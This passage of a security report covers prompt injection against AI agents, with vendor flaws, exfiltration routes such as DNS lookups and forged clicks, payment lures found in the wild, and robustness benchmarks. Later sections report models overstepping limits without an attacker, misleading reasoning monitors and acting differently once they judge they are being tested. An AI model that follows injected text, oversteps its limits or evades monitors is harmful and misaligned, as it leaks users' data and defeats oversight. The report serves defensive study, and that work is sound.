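Customers who rent a finished product can usually make only the last of these repairs, for example by disconnecting a data source. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* also advises customers to limit who can trigger an agent, so that a stranger can't do so by sending an email.

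A filter rule can be very narrow. Researchers at Zenity found that they could steal data from an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for making custom agents. Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months but didn't explain how. The researchers' tests, described in a Cloud Security Alliance post, suggested that Microsoft had mainly trained a classifier to block the particular text they had used.

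Blocking a route that data can leave by covers more attacks, but attackers can look for another route. After ForcedLeak in 2025, Salesforce stopped its Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. In 2026, Zenity planted instructions through the same public sales-lead form, and this time the data left through DNS, the system that looks up the network address for a domain name. If a program looks up a name made of stolen text followed by the attacker's domain, the attacker's name server receives the text in the request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Zenity reported the problem in June and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August. The form still lets strangers write text that an agent will read.

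Microsoft has had the same experience with its Copilot assistants. After EchoLeak, it patched a one-click attack called Reprompt in January 2026, about five months after researchers reported it, according to The Next Web. Some of the EchoLeak researchers, now at Cato AI Labs, then described three more attacks, collectively called ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that one attack again put data in an image address, which Bing fetched. In another, Copilot created a document containing an address that Microsoft's own background software opened. The third got past the network limits on Copilot's code sandbox. Each attack needed a separate patch, and Microsoft released the patches between 17 September and 15 November.

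### One flaw from report to repair

CVE-2026-21520 is another flaw in Copilot Studio. An attacker could enter instructions in a SharePoint form, and an agent that processed the entry could send company data to the attacker's server. Capsule Security, which found the flaw, calls it ShareLeak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves an identifier |
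| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft deploys the patch |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes a short record of the flaw |
| 24 January 2026 | CISA records no known exploitation |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes the details |

The repair took 52 days, and the details came out 90 days later. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the service. But the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes only an attacker without an account being able to view sensitive information over a network. It doesn't mention forms or describe the repair. From January to April, customers who wanted to check for past attacks could not have learned from it which entries to search.

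*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* dates the patch to 15 January, and Claw Times (2026) reports that the patch did not fully stop the leak. The latter report is probably a misreading, since Microsoft's record lists an official fix and Capsule's own launch announcement describes the flaw as patched.

Capsule publicly disclosed a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce at the same time. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described". The company also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, which should help against attacks that Capsule never tried.

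### Identifiers, scores and disputes

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. Microsoft assigns numbers for its own products. Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For a flaw whose effects stay within one system's authority, version 3.1 of CVSS adds two parts:

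$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)],$$
$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI.$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft rated the ShareLeak flaw high for confidentiality ($C = 0.56$) and zero for the other two, so the impact score is 3.60. The attack works over a network ($AV = 0.85$), is simple ($AC = 0.77$), and needs no account ($PR = 0.85$) or user action ($UI = 0.85$), so the exploitability score is 3.89. The sum, rounded up, is 7.5, which counts as high severity.

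The severity score depends on small judgements. If Microsoft had decided that an employee must take part in the attack, the score would have been 6.5. If it had decided that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable system's authority, a slightly different formula would have given 8.6. Both questions are hard to settle when the vulnerable system is an agent that works on someone's behalf and connects several systems. The formula also has no term for how often the injection works or how much data a particular customer has connected.

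Other ratings of the same flaw also differ. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it "Critical", one step above the CVSS rating, and lists an estimated 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days. CISA rated the technical impact "total", although the impact part of the CVSS score is based only on the loss of confidentiality.

The Agentforce flaw got no CVE record. CSO Online (2026) describes it as "critical" but says it reportedly did not meet the criteria for an identifier. Disagreement over whether such flaws qualify is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. A CVE record normally describes a particular flaw that a vendor can fix. If a model's tendency to follow injected text counts as a vulnerability, every product built on a language model has one that may never be fixed. A vendor can block a particular route for injected text and, if only that route counts,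 call the flaw fixed while the tendency remains. The vendor can also blame the customer for connecting the data and switching off approval, and the customer can reply that the product shipped that way.

The catalogue's categories also reflect older software. Microsoft filed ShareLeak under command injection, where a program fails to neutralise special elements in its input, but instructions injected into a language model may contain no such elements.

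People who find flaws have reasons to prefer a high rating. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that Capsule published both flaws as it launched a product meant to stop such attacks. This commercial interest doesn't make its findings wrong, and Microsoft confirmed one of them by fixing it. But before relying on anyone's rating, an operator should look at what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and what they could reach by doing so.

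### What attackers are doing

Researchers found EchoLeak, ShareLeak and ReLeak, and there are no reports of customers losing data to them. To find out what attackers actually try, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, and published the results in April 2026. Software first looked for phrases common in injections, such as "if you are an AI", which mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results.

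Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. One sent unwanted AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data. Others told agents to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. Google also saw little use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

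The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out email and most social media, and a search for known phrases would miss an injection written like ordinary office mail. The study is therefore better evidence that crude attacks are common than that sophisticated ones are rare.

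The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites in the same month. One gave an agent a PayPal link and full instructions for paying $5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected that attackers were sharing tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two reports.

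Another security company, Zscaler, found a real site that offered a Python library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of 26 models paid when Zscaler tested the attack in a sandbox. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount, so there is no sign that the attack earned anything.

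Criminals are also discussing indirect prompt injection more. Bitsight, which monitors online crime, studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67% (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for the technique. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish how many attacks have succeeded.

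The evidence is stronger for malicious add-ons. The security company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills in public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, though some of the growth may reflect an increase in available skills. Another campaign, discussed in Bitsight's forums, used roughly 7,600 fake GitHub repositories to spread malware, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. These attacks require only that someone install the wrong tool, so an operator can prevent many of them by checking where each tool comes from.

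## Whether newer models resist attack better

In developers' own tests, models released in 2026 follow injected instructions much less often than their predecessors. The improvement varies widely from test to test, and the most capable model isn't always the most resistant.

### A benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it published a benchmark comparison of its own models and other developers' models. The benchmark came from a partnership with Gray Swan, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and other developers. Contestants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, trying to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying files or moving money. The organisers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic ran these attacks on each model with extended thinking. The table gives the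 chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 rests on very few attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Opus 5. If each attack ran once, that is about six successes out of 1,130 for the older model and two for the newer one. Suppose each scenario has 40 attacks, the attacker picks 15 of them at random, and only one of the 40 works. The attacker finds it with probability 15/40, so that one attack adds

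$$\frac{1}{28} \times \frac{15}{40} \approx 1.3\%$$

to the model's average over all 28 scenarios. The whole drop from 5.5% to 2.0% could therefore come from three or four attacks. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to put down to chance, because Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% corresponds to about 35 successful attacks.

A fixed set of attacks can still distort a comparison between developers, because an attack fits the models its author practised on. Anthropic therefore warns that the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a target in the original contest, isn't directly comparable with the rest. Added safeguards probably don't explain Claude's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models without them and tested the others through their public services, which may have included some.

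The low rates also come from human-written attacks that couldn't adapt to the model under test. On an earlier set of scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than human contestants had, so a strong automated attacker might succeed against Opus 5 considerably more than 2.0% of the time.

Comparisons over a longer period are harder because developers keep replacing their tests. Anthropic retired its previous Gray Swan benchmark after Claude models scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its injection tests for the same reason. These scores suggest real progress against known attacks. In an older Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported, rivals of Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%. That test used different attacks, so comparing its results with newer ones would not measure a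 year's improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, which adds attacks from an April contest. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one, so the larger set seems to be harder, and Astra's 8.5% on it can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% on the smaller set. Multiplying Astra's rate by the ratio of Sol's two rates gives $8.5 \times 20.0/27.0 \approx 6.3\%$, which would still be higher than Opus 5's. But the added attacks may not have affected both OpenAI models equally, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Both comparisons also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so they don't show which current model is hardest to attack.

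OpenAI's internal test shows a much larger gain. The success rate per attempt for indirect injections fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, a factor of 18, compared with a factor of about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The two factors measure slightly different things, since OpenAI's test counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts series of 15. The internal test also uses GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra against an attacker of the same kind, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of attacker.

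Other developers publish figures that are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Meta, for example, reports results for its separate filters, which cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Those figures measure the filters, so they are little evidence of how a Meta model would behave without them.

### Does capability bring resistance?

The late-2025 competition found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. A more capable model might be better at recognising that it shouldn't follow instructions in an email, but it might also be better at carrying them out if it is fooled.

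Whether newer Anthropic models resist attack better depends heavily on the setting. The next table compares four of the company's models with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The first column repeats the results from the fixed benchmark, and the others give attack success rates per attempt in tests with stronger attackers.

| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding | Operating a screen | Browser |
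|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

More capable models do not always resist attack better. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes the Opus and Mythos classes as more capable, and Sonnet 5 does worse than Mythos 5 on the fixed attacks and when operating a screen. In the browser, however, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in only 9.

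The table also shows that a fixed benchmark can miss large differences between models. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same score in the first column, but Opus 4.8 failed 34 times as often in the browser. The benchmark would be almost no help to a company choosing between them for a mail assistant that opens web pages.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also give mixed evidence. Sol, the most capable, was the most resistant to Gray Swan's attacks, and Luna was the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's indirect test, with attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These differences are small, but they show no sign of the large advantage Sol had against Gray Swan's attacks.

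### What else could explain the differences

The evidence is strongest for targeted training, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it. For example, hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues cut by about two-thirds the share of tasks in which paid attackers broke GPT-5-Mini. Two releases of a commercial model differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. OpenAI nevertheless credits Astra's resistance to more training against GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tied on the fixed attacks, which suggests that resistance doesn't automatically improve with each release.

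Training might also explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in the browser and so well elsewhere. A general lack of ability should have hurt its results in coding too, so the cause looks more like a gap in its training or a peculiarity of the browser test. Anthropic doesn't offer an explanation.

Reasoning before acting has no consistent effect on how well a model resists attack. Extended thinking cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts, but raised them in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. For Sonnet 5, it lowered the rate from 6.04% to 2.25% when the model operated a screen and made almost no difference in the other two settings. For Opus 5, all the differences were below one percentage point. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect an injection, but perhaps also more opportunity to generate a justification for following it.

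The effect of model size is the hardest to judge. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their commercial models, and larger models usually get different training as well. Weak models can also look safe because they try to follow the attacker's instructions but fail.

Changes in the tests can create a false trend or hide a real one. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test that Anthropic published in February 2026. In the July test, attackers broke the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios seem more likely to explain the change than the newer model being so much easier to fool.

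The July coding test could also overstate progress, because its attacker had practised on earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was among them, some of the attacks would have been better suited to it than to Opus 5.

OpenAI acknowledges this bias in its jailbreak tests. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on its fixed set of prompts, because the attacking models had written those prompts to break earlier GPT models. To check whether Astra's resistance extended to other attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. It also ran a separate test in which unfamiliar attackers adapted over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

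The same problem may affect the results of an OpenAI test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a message board whose posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. If it used Sol's mistakes to guide those revisions, the test would be unusually hard for Sol.

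### Attacks on finished products

While developers were reporting lower failure rates, outside researchers kept finding ways to attack the products built on these models. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams that published attacks within about ten days in July. Manifold Security's team attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it never checked that a click was real. Any other extension in the browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

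A model that ignored every injected instruction would still have been exposed to the forged-click attack, because the click started one of the extension's own tasks and Claude had no suspicious text to resist. Anthropic's injection tests don't measure flaws of this kind, which need to be fixed in the extension's code. According to Adversa AI, a security company, the July research also covered ChatGPT's connectors and memory poisoning. All four attacks became public before Opus 5 came out on 24 July, so they aren't evidence against its scores.

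At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs hijacked five browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini, using only an email or a calendar invitation. LMG Security (2026) reports that the user didn't have to click anything, and that two of the five vendors said there was nothing to fix. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes what appears to be the same research. The attacks crossed from one logged-in browser tab to another, and approval prompts didn't reliably stop them all. The research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Opus 5 had been out for less than two weeks, so Zenity may well have developed its attack on Claude in Chrome against an earlier model.

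Demonstrations like these can succeed even when failure rates in developers' tests are low. A researcher can publish after one success without saying how many attempts failed, and a developer's average can be low even if one attack works almost every time in a certain situation. Johann Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode challenges Anthropic's results most directly, because it worked in most of his few runs against the same model and safeguards that had stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

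The attackers in Anthropic's tests could practise on the scenarios, but they could use only the routes that Anthropic had thought to include. For earlier models, Anthropic also published results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders directly attacked what was then its newest model. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model.

### Two readings of the Opus 5 results

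Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). That is true on the fixed benchmark and on the test in which models operate a screen, but Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better in coding and in the browser without added safeguards. Anthropic more carefully calls Opus 5 its most robust model in the Opus class.

The Decoder went further, with a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. The article explains that Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode, which had also stopped every browser attack on Mythos 5. Without auto mode, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded. This result is therefore better evidence that the safeguards work than that Opus 5 itself resists attack.

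In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) drew a more modest conclusion from the fixed benchmark. He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". His second claim fits the measurements well, since newer models usually do better on the attacks and settings that developers test, though outsiders still find weaknesses elsewhere.

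The first half is more doubtful. One commenter objected that the paper behind Schneier's claim concerns jailbreaks, not injected text, and doesn't prove that injection is impossible to prevent. They accepted that current models may always be confusable, but thought other architectures could avoid this. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, pointed out that a model's weights stay fixed after release, so an attack that works will keep working until the developer changes them.

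## Whether finding and fixing can secure more capable systems

Newer models resist the attacks in developers' tests much better than older ones. But companies are giving agents more work and more access, so the failures that remain can happen more often and do more harm. Finding and fixing can keep up only if the failure rate falls faster than exposure grows and engineers notice failures before one does lasting damage.

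### A small failure rate at volume

In the fixed benchmark that Schneier discussed, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If agents came across a million hostile emails and web pages, and the same rate applied, the expected number of compromises would be

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2{,}000.$$

If each hostile text independently had a 0.2% chance of compromising an assistant, an assistant that read 1,000 of them would have a $1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 86\%$ chance of being compromised at least once. This is an illustration, since nobody knows how many hostile texts agents read or how real attacks compare with the benchmark's.

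Let $N$ be the number of hostile encounters, $p$ the success rate and $h$ the average harm of a success. The expected harm is

$$H = N\,p\,h.$$

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, $p$ fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, a factor of 2.5. If $N$ tripled over the same period, and $h$ doubled because agents started making payments, total harm would still rise by a factor of $3 \times 2 / 2.5 = 2.4$.

An average success rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who knows which attacks work. The benchmark's 0.2% corresponds to about two successful attacks out of 1,130, and an attacker who learned which two they were would send only those. Copies of the same model share their weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on most of them.

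Controls outside the model can also reduce the total. If ordinary code stopped nine in ten of the harmful actions, 200 of the 2,000 compromises would remain. If the agents could not send anything out, none of the compromises could result in data theft, though some could still produce misleading answers.

### Why the method might keep working

**Ordinary software is secure enough without proofs.** People bank and shop with programs that nobody has proved free of flaws. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that security engineers already cope with unpredictable bugs and code too large to interpret easily, so their practices should help with machine learning too. A reader commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives the example of payment fraud. Companies accept some fraud losses every year as a small part of their costs and skip the elaborate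 precautions their security experts would like, yet the financial system hasn't collapsed.

The history of SQL injection only partly supports this argument. According to David C, the attack was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and is now rare because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But programmers had a complete fix to adopt, which nobody has for language models. The commenter recognises that the fraud comparison also assumes the number and power of fraudsters won't suddenly increase. Cheap automated attackers could increase both.

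**Release exposes failures while the stakes are lower.** OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as continuous and says developers can therefore learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It calls this approach iterative deployment. In an earlier post, OpenAI reports that it learned by letting people use its models that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

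OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards afterwards, but access had resumed only several weeks earlier.

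Iterative deployment works only if early failures are mild and their lessons carry over to the next model. OpenAI accepts that the stakes grow as AI becomes more powerful, and that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It might limit such a model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only tools the model had developed.

**Restrictions outside the model don't depend on its judgement.** If the finance manager's assistant has no function for sending mail, it can't send mail, no matter how capable the model is or who has fooled it. This is probably the most solid argument in favour, because it doesn't require a forecast about future models. But the restriction's code has to be correct, and a more capable model may be better at finding mistakes in it. The restriction also has to stay in place when users ask for the missing feature.

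**Smarter models may be harder to fool.** OpenAI expects the most intelligent possible model to resist manipulation better than a human employee, but adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective. A company that runs its email assistant on a cheaper model would gain little from that resistance.

Greater intelligence alone may not make a model resistant to attack, either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that image classifiers could be more accurate than people and still do no better than random guessing once an attacker had altered the pictures. It concluded that robustness is a measure of progress separate from performance. The mixed results for recent language models are consistent with that, though targeted training has clearly helped. Being harder to fool than a person is also a modest standard. An agent that is half as likely as an employee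 to be fooled by each message, but reads a hundred times as many, would still be fooled more often.

### Why it might fail

**Nobody can test every input.** Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or roughly $10^{2400}$. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. Only about one input in $10^{2300}$ is then bad, so random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program doesn't search at random, so they might find one quickly.

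Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this problem has become worse with language models. Earlier research often studied attacks on images and allowed the attacker only small changes, such as altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The limit was artificial, but it let researchers compare defences and sometimes prove that one worked. Even that simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit, because the attacker can enter any text.

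They also argue that results have become harder to evaluate. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and attackers can fool the judge as well. If the defence is a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks the judge misses. Developers update commercial models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same system.

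Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they say this is progress against average attacks and that protection against the worst ones has barely improved. Results published since then mostly fit that distinction, since models have improved much more on static tests than against determined attackers. Rando and colleagues also wrote that people find stronger attacks than automated methods do, but OpenAI's GPT-Red has since broken more scenarios than human contestants, at least in OpenAI's own comparison. Both developers and attackers can therefore search for weaknesses more thoroughly than they could in early 2025.

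Their criticism also applies less to tool misuse than to harmful answers. They grant that the goal of an injection is often clear, and ordinary code can check whether an email went to a stranger. The best reply to the problem of unlimited inputs is that some defences don't need to handle them, as with CaMeL's planner, which never reads the email.

**Attackers use the same improving models.** Every advance that helps developers find failures eventually becomes available to people who want to exploit them. Developers have a head start because they can attack a model before its release, read its private reasoning, and use as much computing power on the search as OpenAI used on GPT-Red. But an attacker needs only one serious failure that the developer hasn't fixed. Smaller companies are in a worse position, because attacks developed against robust models often work on the weaker models they rent.

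**Agents may gain authority faster than companies add controls.** Adding a single tool, a calendar, tripled the number of ways an attacker could steal data through the mail assistant, and someone then has to find and close the new ones. David C warns that breaches may follow as organisations build language models into most applications, just as a wave of breaches followed when they built websites on SQL before dealing with SQL injection.

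Companies can reply that they choose how much access to grant, and some have tightened their defaults after a failure, as Salesforce did when it made confirmation standard for agents' emails. No source here measures both trends, so it is a judgement that one is moving faster than the other. But Anthropic, itself a developer, says that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and supports coordinated limits on the pace of AI development partly for this reason.

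**Finding and fixing works only if people can see the failures and survive them.** Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and improve it. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that they can't do this if the problem is hidden, takes decades to appear, or causes a catastrophe the first time. For example, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have revealed how it harmed people.

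Trying to fix a problem can hide it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive rewards programmers when fewer error messages reach the manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers still have the same trouble. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same flaw, because it removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Similarly, if a company trained its mail assistant until the security alerts stopped, the assistant might learn to do harmful things that don't trigger alerts.

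Important failures have gone unnoticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in a safety filter's coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was not discovered until August because Anthropic's first search of its records had missed it.

The best reply to this argument comes from the same episode. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe, so better logging and searching can reveal some hidden failures. Iteration can also be useful when feedback is slow or incomplete. The injection failures described so far were survivable too. The unauthorised Cline release, for instance, did little damage. The argument is strongest for agents whose first serious mistake would be irreversible.

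### When there is no attacker

So far, the threat has mostly been an outsider who plants text. A model can also take an unauthorised action because it misread a request or pursued its task past a limit it should have respected. OpenAI's report on long-running models and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both say that models took unauthorised actions without an attacker manipulating them.

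Closing all three of the mail assistant's sources of outside text would stop an outside attacker. But an assistant that acts on its own initiative doesn't need a source, so its two stores and two exits would still leave four paths for theft and two for harm that doesn't involve private data. Searching emails for hidden instructions would not close any of these six paths.

Fixes that limit access, such as a missing send function, a read-only token, a spending cap or a sandbox, still apply because they work the same way whether a call results from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own persistence. They do have to meet a higher standard, because a sandbox flaw that ordinary programs would never trigger matters much more if the agent keeps looking for a way to finish its task.

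Checks on single actions become weaker as systems become more capable. OpenAI says that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result that no one would approve. Its new monitor therefore tracks the whole sequence and can pause the session to alert the user.

Several other fixes were designed for a model that was trying to cooperate. Training a model to rank the manager's instructions above an email's helps only if the model follows the manager's instructions. Marking an email as untrusted doesn't prevent bad decisions that have other causes. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planner, but if the planner writes a harmful program, only the policies on tool calls can block it.

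Monitoring a model's written reasoning also assumes that the reasoning is a good guide to what the model is doing. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three main incidents, they missed the one that most concerned the company, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that no real harm was involved. Auto mode's action classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behaviour.

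Anthropic had not anticipated these incidents in its pre-release tests and has since added tests for them. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at rates the company calls concerning. The improvement suggests finding and fixing can help here too. It is hard to know how far the result applies outside the test, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

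Anthropic also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the incidents, because the models kept to their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they did, and because it considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Finding and fixing failures would be much harder with a model that deliberately behaved well only during tests, because the testers would find nothing to fix.

### Security mindset

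Yudkowsky's dialogue distinguishes ordinary paranoia, in which a programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one, from a "security mindset". He considers the core of a security mindset to be the harder work of looking for assumptions that the system's safety depends on and removing them.

His example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The system can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do that. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, since a trick that exposes one hidden file will probably expose the others.

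The better design stores only $f(w)$ for each password $w$, where $f$ is a one-way function, easy to compute and very hard to reverse. At login, the computer applies $f$ to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who steals the file gets values that the system won't accept as passwords. Security no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though an attacker can still guess a weak password such as "password".

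Adding a filter for fake invoice queries to the mail assistant, and then a second filter for the ones the first misses, is ordinary paranoia. Letting the assistant write drafts but not send them removes the need to assume that it will recognise a fake invoice. MIRI's dialogue similarly recommends allowing only methods that an operator has approved, rather than listing and blocking the bad ones. It accepts extra layers as a backup, but says the main defence should work without them.

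This is harder to apply to the model itself, because nobody has found the equivalent of a one-way function for a system that must read a stranger's email and act sensibly on it. The follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats it as a serious problem when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope questions whether the approach carries over to AI in general. He says it assumes that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be hard or valuable. That assumption is open to doubt when the problem is how a model learns, because a training process isn't an attacker looking for the developer's mistakes. It is much less open to doubt for prompt injection, which does involve an attacker.

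### Formal guarantees

In a formal approach, the developer has to show that a system is safe before using it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts that such a demonstration needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
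- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

They argue that testing alone can't give this assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and an adversary, human or AI, may be better at finding one. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

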